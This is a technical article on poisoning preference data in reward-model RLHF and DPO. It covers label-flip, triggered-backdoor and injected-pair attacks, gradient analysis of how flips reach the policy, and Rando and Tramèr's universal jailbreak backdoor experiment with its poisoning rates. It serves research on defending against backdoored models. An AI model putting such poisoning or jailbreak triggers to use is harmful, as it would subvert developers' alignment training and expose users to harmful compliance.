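# Poisoned preference comparisons in reward-model RLHF and in direct preference optimization

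## Two ways of training on comparisons, and what it means to poison them

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a large language model using judgements about which of two responses is better. Each judgement is recorded as a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the preferred one. Developers like comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one or grade one on an absolute scale. Much of the data comes from outside the company that trains the model. This creates an opportunity for data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to change the finished model.

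There are two main ways to train a language model on preference comparisons. The older way trains a separate reward model to score responses, then optimizes the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Researchers usually classify both as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes DPO as especially popular among methods that learn from a fixed, pre-collected set of comparisons.

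Each route is only one part of what developers now do to a model after its initial training on raw text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places preference tuning alongside supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates written responses, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check. When a program scores the answers, there are no comparisons to poison, so *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that it describes as scoring answers by rule.

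The example throughout is a harmless pair of responses from Lambert's book. A user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply bluntly tells them to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single run-through and one or two points to get across. Suppose an annotator, a person paid to judge responses, prefers the warmer reply. Then x is the user's prompt, y⁺ the warm reply and y⁻ the blunt one.

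### The reward-model route

The usual template is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample responses that GPT-3 learned to imitate on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train the reward model. The last step, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

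The model produced by SFT is the starting point for further training. An unchanged copy serves as the reference policy, π_ref, and later training limits how far the model can move from it. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses, π(y|x).

A reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that puts out a single number, r(x, y), in place of the next word. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which links the scores to the chance that a judge prefers one response to another:

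P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The probability depends only on the margin, which is the difference between the two scores. At a margin of 0, each response is equally likely to be preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being preferred at a margin of 1 and an 88% chance at a margin of 2. Adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt therefore doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO relies on this.

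Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, by minimizing

L_R = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

averaged over the dataset. A reward model that puts the warm reply two points ahead incurs a loss of 0.13 on the presentation pair. One that puts the blunt reply two points ahead incurs 2.13. After many thousands of pairs the result is a scoring rule that extends to responses no human has ever judged, and false labels shape that rule just as true ones do.

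The second half of the route looks for a policy whose responses score well without drifting far from the reference policy:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)), with y drawn from π(·|x)

The KL term, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy matches the reference and grows as they diverge, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, that the penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

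Because text comes in discrete units, this objective can't be differentiated directly with respect to the words. The usual solution is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. In each round, the policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the penalty is subtracted from the score. PPO then updates the policy to make responses that did better than expected more likely and those that did worse less likely.

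Best-of-n is a simpler substitute for PPO. The current model writes n responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the model is then fine-tuned on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) chose this method in *Best-of-Venom* because it is conceptually simple and converges quickly. They ran the cycle three times with n = 32 and no explicit KL term. Some developers use best-of-n only when the model is answering users, returning the top-scoring response without changing the model's weights.

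### DPO, and the reward inside the policy

DPO starts from the same penalized objective and solves it on paper. Hold the reward r fixed and define a policy that reweights the reference policy by the exponentiated reward:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition the objective for a single prompt rearranges into

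E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β · KL(π ‖ π_r) + β · log Z(x)

The last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best attainable policy is π_r itself. This is no use directly, since computing Z(x) would mean adding up all possible responses. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it vanishes from the margin, and the margin is all that the Bradley–Terry model needs. Put the policy under training, π_θ, in place of π_r, insert the margin into the reward-model loss, and the DPO loss follows:

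L_DPO = −E[log σ(β · log(π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β · log(π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)))]

Rafailov and colleagues call the quantity β · log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) the implicit reward. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference policy.

With β = 0.1, a common setting, doubling the probability of the warm reply and halving that of the blunt one yields a margin of only 0.14. A margin of 2 requires the ratio between the two probabilities to shift by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Small changes to each token, the word fragments in which a model writes, can produce that shift because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For two replies of fifty tokens each, it is enough to make every token of the warm reply about 1.22 times as probable and every token of the blunt one less probable by the same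 factor.

With flexible enough models and perfect optimization, reward-model RLHF and direct preference optimization produce the same policy from the same comparisons, whether or not some of them are poisoned. Any difference in how well the two methods withstand poisoning must therefore arise because, in practice, models are limited, data is finite and optimization stops early.

### Who writes the text that training acts on

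The most important practical difference is where the responses come from. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two pipelines. PPO trains on responses that the policy generates during training, while DPO trains on a fixed set written beforehand. DPO therefore takes less compute, since it needs no reward model and no slow text generation during training.

In the presentation example, DPO trains directly on the two stored replies, raising the probability of one relative to the other. The rest of the model's behaviour changes only because the same weights produce it. Reward-model RLHF uses the stored replies only to train the reward model. PPO then trains the policy on the reward model's scores for answers the policy generates itself.

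DPO directly trains the model to favour the response that the attacker marks as preferred. With a reward model, the attacker can corrupt the scores, but the policy must still produce the kind of response the attacker wants before a corrupted score can reinforce it. Rando and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that their attacker can neither choose nor label what the policy writes during PPO.

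The attacker may still influence the prompts used in PPO. Rando and Tramèr assume that developers reuse the reward model's training prompts for PPO, so anything the attacker planted in a prompt appears again there. Ivison and colleagues note that most work either does this or uses a generic pool of likely user queries. If the PPO prompts came from a separate, clean pool, a planted string would never appear during PPO, and the policy could not be rewarded for responding to it.

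### Three kinds of poisoned comparison

The simplest attack is the label flip. The attacker swaps the preferred and rejected labels without changing the text of the responses, so the blunt reply to the nervous speaker now counts as the better one. In Yang and colleagues' formal definition, the attacker picks at most K of N comparisons and reverses their labels. A careless annotator may produce as many wrong labels as a malicious one, but the attacker can choose which comparisons to mislabel. For a simplified class of policies, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that each flip shifts the DPO gradient by a fixed amount.

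A flip can also depend on a trigger, a fixed string that the attacker adds to the prompt before swapping the labels. The attacker hopes the model will learn to prefer the warm reply to an ordinary prompt and the blunt reply to a prompt that contains the string. Security researchers call this a backdoor. It is harder to notice than a general change of behaviour because a developer who tests the finished model without the string sees nothing wrong.

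To inject a pair, the attacker adds a new comparison containing a newly written response. Baumgärtner and colleagues studied an attacker who wants the model to mention a chosen company or group favourably or unfavourably. They had another language model write responses that did so, and entered many of these as preferred over responses that the original dataset had marked as rejected. The attack uses no trigger, and the new responses closely resemble the originals. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analyse a more powerful attacker mathematically. They assume the attacker can find a pair of responses that differ in any direction the attack requires, which a real attacker could not count on.

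What an attacker can do depends on their role in producing the data. An annotator who only ranks responses can only flip labels. To plant a trigger, the annotator must also write the prompts. Annotators did both for the Anthropic dataset that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, each ranking the responses to their own prompts. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, consider triggered attacks less practical because they require control over the prompts, though they too see the growing use of outsourced annotation as a weak point.

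Public datasets are the obvious route for injecting poisoned pairs. Human labels are expensive, so developers often download comparisons that others have collected, and anyone who can alter such a dataset before the download can poison it in any way. Some public comparisons were not labeled by annotators at all. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset derives its labels from votes on Reddit posts, which suggests that people who coordinate their posts and votes could influence both the responses and the labels.

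Users are a third source of poisoned comparisons. Rando and Tramèr warn that curation may become harder if developers automatically train on feedback from chat interfaces open to millions of untrusted people. A user can put a trigger in the prompt and choose the worse of two answers, but cannot write the answers. InstructGPT's users had less influence over the comparisons because they supplied prompts while the contractors ranked the answers, and OpenAI kept at most 200 prompts per user ID.

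### Measuring whether an attack worked

In reward-model RLHF, researchers can test for poison before they use the reward model to train the policy. They add the trigger to each prompt in a set of held-out comparisons and measure the reward model's accuracy on these triggered pairs, which is how often it gives the higher score to the response that the human preferred. Guessing would give 50%, and accuracy well below that means the trigger has reversed the reward model's preferences. Even without poison, Rando and Tramèr's 7-billion-parameter reward model reached only 73% on ordinary test pairs, because people often disagree about which response is better. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are, and it can't show whether the policy will learn the reversed preference.

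A common measure of the policy itself is the clean reward score, the score that a reward model trained without poison gives to the policy's responses. Rando and Tramèr had each policy answer 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. They removed the trigger before scoring so that any gap in the scores reflected only the answers. Pathmanathan and colleagues use the same kind of gap for triggered attacks. For plain flips, which have no triggered version, they compare the poisoned policy's responses with those of a policy trained on clean data, and they check the scores against GPT-4's harmfulness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Clean reward scores work well for comparing policies within a study but can mislead across studies, because two reward models need not share a zero point or a scale.

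The attack success rate is easier to interpret. Sanderson and colleagues define it as the probability that the final policy responds to a test prompt containing the trigger with one of a stated set of unwanted behaviours, and they judged the responses by hand. They also run the prompts without the trigger, since a model that misbehaves everywhere has no hidden backdoor. Baumgärtner and colleagues measure a similar rate without a trigger, counting the share of responses that mention the target with the intended slant. They used a language model to judge slant, and it agreed with human readers on 90.2% of 480 samples. A success rate depends heavily on what counts as success, and a policy can shift a good deal towards the attacker's goal before any single response meets that definition.

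### The question, and four answers

The extra step in the reward-model route might protect the policy from poisoned comparisons, or DPO might be safer because it has no second model to corrupt. Published poisoning rates (poisoned examples as a share of a stated training set) don't settle which is safer, because they range from a fraction of 1% for some triggered attacks to 25% or more for the plain flips that Pathmanathan and colleagues tested. There are four candidate answers.

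Rando and Tramèr argue that using a reward model makes the policy harder to poison, because the reward model is easy to corrupt but its corruption doesn't pass easily to the policy. By contrast, Baumgärtner and colleagues argue that each round of optimization against a poisoned reward model strengthens the attacker's pattern. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that DPO is easier to attack, because an attacker who selects the right comparisons needs far fewer of them. Nika and colleagues find that neither method is safer in general, and that which is safer depends on factors such as how far the attacker's target is from the reference policy.

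## How a flipped label reaches the policy

Training adjusts a model by following a gradient, a vector that combines the direction and strength of the change from each comparison. For the two replies to the nervous speaker, let P = σ(margin) be the model's current estimate of the chance that a judge prefers the warm one. The true label pushes the margin up with strength 1 − P, which shrinks as P rises. If an attacker flips the label, the comparison instead pushes the margin down with strength P. At a margin of 0, both pushes have strength 0.5. At a margin of 2.20, where P is 0.9, the true label pushes up with strength 0.1 and the flipped one pushes down with strength 0.9. The two strengths always add up to 1, so a flip changes the push on the margin by 1 at every stage of training.

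Both pipelines share this property because both minimize the same logistic loss, with DPO's implicit reward taking the place of the reward model's score.

### The gradient shift from a single flip

Yang, Xu and Lai turn this observation into a theorem about DPO in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. It covers log-linear policies, which describe each response by a fixed vector of features ψ(x, y) and have one adjustable weight per feature, so that π_θ(y|x) is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)). Let o be +1 if the label prefers the first response and −1 if it prefers the second, and let Δψ be the first response's features minus the second's. DPO's margin is then m = β·Δψ·(θ − θ_ref), where θ_ref holds the reference policy's weights. The comparison contributes the following to the gradient of the loss:

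before the flip: −oβ · σ(−om) · Δψ

after the flip: +oβ · σ(om) · Δψ

Since σ(om) + σ(−om) = 1, the difference is oβΔψ. This does not depend on the current weights θ, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training, and the shifts from several flips add up.

An appendix to the paper gives the matching identity for reward models, which differs only in lacking the factor β. If the score is linear in the features, r(x, y) = φ·ψ(x, y), flipping a label shifts the reward model's gradient by oΔψ.

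The theorem is more complicated for real language models because they learn their features as they train. The shift still has an exact formula, but the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities replaces Δψ, and that difference changes as the weights change. For reward models, the identity describes how a flip affects the scores, but the paper gives no guarantee about the policy that a developer later trains on those scores.

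Because the shifts add up, their sum matters more than the number of flips. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, prove that two sets of flips with the same summed shift in feature differences produce the same reward function. Their proof assumes frozen features and an attacker who can set any share of annotators preferring each response. They then tested whether the result holds under ordinary DPO training of whole models, using Llama 2 and Phi-3.5 models from 2023 and 2024. They started from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make responses longer, and looked for a smaller set of flips with the same sum.

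On a dataset of about 161,000 comparisons, the smaller set had 20% to 30% fewer flips. It still lengthened the responses, but by less. For Phi-3.5-mini, the increase fell from 55% to 27%. On about 74,000 comparisons, the reduction in flips was only 8% to 13%, and the attack mostly kept its strength. The fixed-feature theory therefore describes whole-model training only roughly. But it does show that the poisoning rate is an incomplete measure of an attack, because two attacks with the same effect can have different rates.

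### Why the two pipelines agree in the ideal case

The two identities differ only by β, and substituting φ = β(θ − θ_ref) removes that difference. DPO's margin becomes φ·Δψ, the same as the linear reward model's. The two losses are then the same function, so they have the same minimum on any set of comparisons.

Reward-model RLHF still has to turn its scores into a policy. For a log-linear policy, reweighting the reference policy by the exponentiated reward adds φ/β to the reference weights, giving θ_ref + φ/β, the same θ that DPO reached in one step. This equivalence holds whether or not the labels are true, so it also applies to poisoned data.

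This result requires exact optimization. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) explicitly assumes an oracle that solves each optimization problem perfectly. If training also penalizes large weights, as in the analysis by Nika and colleagues, the result also requires DPO's penalty to be β² times the reward model's, or one hundredth of it at β = 0.1.

The comparisons must also be varied enough to determine the margin between any two responses the policy might write. Kusaka and colleagues formalize this by requiring every possible Δψ to be a combination of those in the dataset. Otherwise, many reward functions fit the labels equally well, and which one training finds depends on details such as the starting weights.

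Finally, the reward model and the DPO policy must be able to express the same preferences. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that RLHF and DPO produce equally good policies when every reward function available to the reward model corresponds to a policy available to DPO, and vice versa. This holds even if neither model can represent the true preferences, so the result is useful for studying poisoned data, where an attacker's labels need not follow any pattern that a model can fit exactly.

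### Random flips and triggered flips in a two-response example

This example uses illustrative numbers that don't come from any of the papers. Suppose the warm and blunt replies are the only possible responses, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. Many annotators compare them, and 90% prefer the warm one. Training settles where the upward and downward pushes balance, at P = 0.9 and a margin of ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

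If an attacker flips 10% of the labels at random, the share favouring the warm reply falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The margin falls to 1.52, but the warm reply still wins. Random flips can reverse the preference only if they affect more than half the labels.

The reference policy gives both responses equal probability, so the trained policy's odds between them are exp(margin/β). At β = 1 the policy reproduces the annotators' proportions, but β = 0.1 multiplies every margin by ten before exponentiation.

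| Labels flipped | Labels favouring the warm reply | Margin | Probability of the warm reply at β = 1 | Probability of the warm reply at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 | 90% | All but 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 82% | All but 1 in 3.8 million |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 58% | 96% |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 | 42% | 4% |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 | 10% | 1 in 3.5 billion |

Both pipelines give these figures. With a reward model, β enters in the second stage, when the policy converts a score difference into odds, while in DPO it is part of the loss. In both cases a low β makes the policy nearly deterministic, so its choice depends mostly on which response has the majority of labels. At β = 0.1, flipping 40% of the labels hardly harms this policy, but flipping 60% makes it choose the worse response nearly every time.

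A trigger lets the attacker win that majority with few flipped labels. If the string appears only in comparisons that the attacker has flipped, 10% of the labels in those comparisons favour the warm reply, so the ideal margin on triggered prompts is −2.20. A model that can distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones, and trains until it has fitted both, fully reverses its preference on triggered prompts and keeps it intact on ordinary ones, whether the triggered comparisons make up 10% of the dataset or 0.1%. If the string also appeared in clean comparisons, the attacker would need to flip only a little over half of the comparisons containing it.

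### Why the poisoning rate still matters

Training usually stops before the model has fitted every comparison. To show how this affects rare poison, we can change the example's margin to w + v·t, where t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The weight w captures the general preference for warm replies, and v captures the exception for prompts with the trigger. Both start at zero. A share ε of the comparisons contain the trigger and have flipped labels, and the rest are clean.

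On average, a clean comparison pushes the margin up by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and a triggered one pushes it down by 0.4. Every comparison acts on w, so the initial push on w is 0.4(1 − 2ε) upwards. Only triggered comparisons act on v, so the initial push on v is 0.4ε downwards. At ε = 0.5%, the two pushes are 0.396 and 0.002, so the model initially learns the exception about 200 times more slowly than the rule.

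The gap narrows as training proceeds. Once w is close to 2.20, the model assigns the warm reply a high probability of winning on triggered prompts too, so each flipped label produces a larger error. The gradient on v grows in magnitude from 0.4ε to about 0.8ε. If training time is measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, plain gradient descent brings w within 0.1 of its final value after about 27 units, but the triggered margin turns negative only after roughly 700. With a poisoning rate of 5%, it would turn negative in about a tenth of that time.

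More passes over the data therefore only partly compensate for a low poisoning rate, because preference training is usually short; Kusaka and colleagues ran three passes in their DPO experiments. If batch size and learning rate stay the same, the total push on v during a pass depends on the number of triggered flips in the data, so adding clean comparisons lowers the rate without weakening the attack by the same factor. Common optimizers such as Adam also strengthen the attack because they divide each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, which enlarges the updates to weights that rarely receive a push.

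Real networks have no separate weight v. The string passes through the same layers as the rest of the prompt, and a distinctive string may be easier to pick up than this sketch suggests. Still, the sketch explains why attacks can succeed at very low poisoning rates, yet work better at higher ones.

### What β does to the cost of an attack

Yang, Xu and Lai derive a minimum number of flips for log-linear DPO. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at weights θ†, and let g† be the gradient of the clean loss at that point. On clean data g† would pull the weights away from θ†, so the flips must cancel it. The features have length at most 1, which means Δψ has length at most 2 and each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. Cancelling g† therefore takes at least

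‖g†‖/(2β)

flips. This is a floor, and the real cost may be higher because flips that point in different directions partly cancel one another.

The paper concludes from the formula that, for a fixed g†, a low β protects DPO because each flip shifts the gradient by less. In experiments, however, Pathmanathan and colleagues found DPO easier to poison at lower β.

The explanation is that g† does not stay fixed when β changes. Leaving aside the paper's extra penalty on distance from the reference weights, which the standard DPO loss does not have,

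g† = β · Σ (P_i − a_i) · Δψ_i

where P_i is the probability that the target policy's margin assigns to the first response winning comparison i, and a_i is 1 if the clean label prefers that response and 0 otherwise. The β in front cancels the one in the bound. What remains is the β inside P_i, and it works in the attacker's favour, because at low β a smaller margin is enough to move the policy a given distance.

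In the two-response example with 1,000 comparisons, 900 favour the warm reply, and the two replies have features of +1 and −1. The attacker wants the policy to choose the blunt reply 99% of the time, so the warm reply's log-odds must be −4.60. At β = 1, the margin must also be −4.60. At most 10 labels can then favour the warm reply, so the attacker has to flip 890. At β = 0.1, the margin only needs to be −0.46, so 387 labels can still favour the warm reply and the attacker has to flip 513. The bound gives exactly these numbers. In the ideal case, the reward-model route requires the same numbers of flips, because its policy step divides by the same β.

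Yang, Xu and Lai add the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² to their loss, and its contribution to the bound grows as β shrinks. If λ is large and fixed, lowering β can therefore make the attack harder.

Their experiments do not test this. On real data, they trained log-linear models on frozen text features, with β = 1 throughout. In one run, flipping 7 of 50 comparisons left the trained policy about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the intended target. They had built the target from a known set of flips, so the run confirms that the gradient arithmetic works when a solution exists. It provides little evidence about how often an attacker could find a solution for a language model.

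### Where the equivalence breaks

The most visible departure from the ideal is that PPO learns from responses the policy writes itself. If q is the policy's current probability of writing the blunt one of the two replies, and a poisoned reward model puts that reply ahead by a margin of Δr, the average initial push on its log-odds is q(1 − q)·Δr. That is a quarter of the margin at q = 0.5 but only about a thousandth at q = 0.001, because the policy then rarely writes the blunt reply. DPO's initial push on the same log-odds is β/2 per flipped comparison, whatever q is, because the blunt reply is already in the dataset. In theory the two methods lead to the same policy, but PPO may barely move towards it.

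Preference datasets often contain a given pair of responses only once, with one label. In both methods, a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately can then keep lowering its loss by widening the margin between the two responses. With no opposing labels to limit the margin, the loss never reaches a minimum, and the margin depends on the amount of training. When DPO memorizes a flipped comparison this way, it changes the policy directly. When a reward model memorizes one, the policy is affected only if it generates something that the reward model scores similarly.

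DPO also approaches its optimum more slowly at low β. In the log-linear case, with plain gradient descent and equal learning rates, its margin at β = 0.1 initially moves one hundredth as fast as the reward model's. Adam reduces the gap to roughly a factor of ten. However, the reward-model route requires a second optimization. The two-response example reaches billions-to-one odds only after a long run, and a developer who stops PPO early gets a policy much closer to the reference.

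The reward model also has to score responses that no annotator compared, so its generalization matters as much as its fit. Shi and colleagues argue that a reward model is easier to learn than a policy because it needs only one score for a finished response, while a policy must learn how each token affects the final reward, given everything the reference policy might write next. In a two-token task where only k of d features affect the reward's first-token term, they prove that the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k·log(d)/n with n comparisons, against d/n for DPO. They also trained GPT-2-large, a 2019 model, on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons and found that explicit reward learning pulled ahead of DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

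None of that work involves poisoned data, and better generalization could help either the defender or the attacker. A reward model that needs fewer comparisons to find the real pattern should average out random flips sooner. But a trigger is also a simple pattern, so the model could learn it from fewer examples too.

Shi and colleagues' results on mismatched models can also be applied to poisoned labels. With unlimited data, the reward-model route does at least as well as DPO when the reward model is flexible enough and the policy is not, and DPO does at least as well in the opposite case. Their proofs hold for whatever reward function underlies the labels. Reversing every label on triggered prompts is equivalent to negating the reward margins on those prompts, so the proofs still hold. The pipeline that is better at learning genuine preferences is therefore also better at learning the attacker's.

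Such mismatches are common because the reward model and the policy often differ in size. InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Kusaka and colleagues prove that, with frozen features, removing features never makes a given attack harder, which suggests that a small reward model could be an easier target than a large policy. The result does not cover models that learn their features during training.

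The reference policy sets a further limit, because a reversed preference does not always reverse the output. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the ideal policy's log-odds as

log-odds = reference log-odds + margin/β

The two-response example assumed even reference odds, so the first term was zero. If instead both replies are fifty tokens long and the reference policy makes each token of the warm reply 1.82 times as probable as its counterpart in the blunt one, the reference log-odds in favour of the warm reply are 30. A fully reversed margin of −2.20 at β = 0.1 subtracts only 22, which leaves log-odds of 8, so the warm reply is still about 3,000 times as likely as the blunt one.

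Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO and the reward-model route optimize different objectives in such cases. That seems right if each pair has one fixed label, because DPO then keeps pushing the margin in the labelled direction. If the labels occur in the proportions that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, both ideal solutions satisfy the equation above and the two routes still agree. In practice, DPO can still train on a stored reply that the policy would almost never write, but it does not necessarily move further than PPO. In the mathematical analysis by Nika and colleagues, DPO tends to stay closer to the reference policy than the reward-model route does, and this tendency is stronger when the attacker's target is more distant.

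## The case that the reward-model route filters poison

The view that a reward model makes poisoning harder rests mainly on one experiment. Rando and Tramèr (preprint 2023, ICLR 2024) found that changing a policy took about ten times as much poisoned data as corrupting the reward model it was trained against.

Their attacker is an annotator who wants to plant a universal jailbreak, a trigger that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request. Earlier backdoors in language models were mostly narrower, such as ones that made the model speak badly of one chosen name.

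### The design

Rando and Tramèr simulated the annotator by editing Anthropic's public comparison data from 2022. People had judged which reply was more helpful in one part of that dataset and which was more harmless in the other. The researchers poisoned only the harmlessness part, harmless-base, which held about 42,500 comparisons. They added the trigger to the end of the prompt and swapped the labels in a random share of these comparisons, ranging from 0.5% (212) to 10% (4,253).

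They trained Llama 2 models, released in 2023, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They first ran SFT on the preferred responses from both parts of the data, including the poisoned ones. They then trained reward models of both sizes on harmless-base and ran PPO on policies of both sizes, always with a 7B reward model. PPO reused the prompts from reward model training, so the trigger was as common in PPO as in the comparisons. They judged each policy by comparing the clean reward scores of its answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger.

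Reward-model RLHF allows separate measurements of the reward model and the policy. A reward model is poisoned if it misranks stored responses when the trigger is present. A policy is poisoned if the trigger changes what it writes. A poisoned reward model does not guarantee a poisoned policy.

### Poisoning the reward model

The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the human label on about 2,200 test pairs.

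| Comparisons poisoned | 7B, ordinary pairs | 7B, triggered pairs | 13B, ordinary pairs | 13B, triggered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

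Flipping 212 comparisons lowered the 7B model's accuracy on triggered pairs from 73.3% to 42.5%, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs didn't suffer at any poisoning rate, so a developer who tested the reward model in the usual way would have no reason to suspect it. Six other triggers, one of them a single token long, had a similar effect.

A completely successful attack would make the model exactly reverse its preferences on pairs containing the trigger, so its agreement with people would fall from 74.4% on ordinary pairs to 25.6% on triggered ones, not to zero. The 28.2% at a poisoning rate of 5% is therefore close to a full reversal, and the 42.5% at 0.5% is about two thirds of the way there.

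Rando and Tramèr also plotted each test pair's margin without the trigger against its margin with it. For a clean reward model, the two rose together. As the poisoning rate increased, the relationship turned negative and grew stronger, so the pairs the model ranked by the largest margins without the trigger tended to be those it misranked by the largest margins with it. A 0.5% poisoning rate still corrupted the model, but less than a 5% rate did.

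This evidence doesn't suggest that the reward model filters out much poison. It learned the attacker's exception when one comparison in 200 was poisoned. Any resistance the pipeline has must come mostly from the next step.

### Poisoning the policy

The standard PPO runs produced no working backdoor at poisoning rates up to 4%. At 5%, the triggered answers of both the 7B and 13B policies became more harmful, and at 10% the effect was stronger.

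The runs at 4% and 5% provide the best evidence for a filter. The 7B reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs was 30.4% in the 4% run and 28.2% in the 5% run, so its preferences were almost fully reversed in both, yet only the 5% run produced a backdoored policy. The evidence at 0.5% is less clear because the reward model was only partly reversed, which gave the policy a weaker incentive to change.

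In two sample conversations from the paper, the policies trained at 4% poisoning decline or dodge a harmful request with or without the trigger. At 5%, they stop refusing when the trigger is present. The average clean reward score for ordinary prompts held steady throughout, which Rando and Tramèr take as a sign that the backdoor would be hard to detect. But in the same two conversations, the policies trained at 10% answer the untriggered prompt with only dots. Such an answer can score well on harmlessness, but users would soon complain.

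A rate of 5% means about 2,100 poisoned comparisons, which Rando and Tramèr call likely impractical. Whether it is depends on how many people produce the data. If 40 contractors, as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, shared the work equally, two of them could reach 5% by poisoning everything they handled, provided they also wrote the prompts. Reaching 5% would be much harder with thousands of annotators or with checks on each person's labels.

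Rando and Tramèr's experiment compared PPO with SFT and did not include DPO. The claim that reward-model RLHF resists poison better than DPO therefore depends on later work, such as Pathmanathan and colleagues' report that DPO can be poisoned at a rate of 0.5%. Baumann (2024), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, also applied the universal jailbreak attack to DPO and a related method, ORPO, and questioned how robust they are.

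### Why the policy might resist

The best-fitting explanation is that PPO can reinforce a harmful answer only after the policy has generated one, and the attacker cannot make it do so. For illustration, suppose the policy initially complies with one triggered request in 1,000, and PPO samples one answer per prompt. At a poisoning rate of 5%, one pass over the data includes about 2,100 triggered prompts and yields about two harmful answers to reinforce. At 0.5%, it would take around five passes to expect one. A higher rate therefore helps the attacker both by corrupting the reward model more thoroughly and by giving the policy more chances to produce the rewarded behaviour. Rando and Tramèr point to both effects, but they changed the two together and can't say how much each contributed.

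They tested a related idea, that a policy trained only to be harmless might learn to avoid answering at all, which would leave few harmful answers to reward. They added the helpfulness comparisons to both the reward model's training and PPO, with 3% of the data poisoned, but the backdoor generalized no better than before. This rules out one simple remedy for the attacker, but it doesn't measure how often the policy produced harmful answers during training.

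The KL penalty could also hold the policy back. Rando and Tramèr train with this penalty but do not propose it as a cause of the resistance, and they adjusted its strength only to prevent badly formed text. The equation for the ideal policy's log-odds indicates the penalty's likely effect. Suppose the reference policy complies with one triggered request in 1,000 and β is 0.1. If the poisoned reward model scores compliance 0.3 points above refusal, the ideal policy complies only 2% of the time, but if the gap is 1 point, it complies 96% of the time.

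The penalty would thus suppress weak corruption and let strong corruption through. Since the corrupted margins grew with the poisoning rate, this could produce a threshold like the one in the experiment. But the penalty can't explain why the reward-model route should be safer than DPO, because DPO's ideal solution satisfies the same equation.

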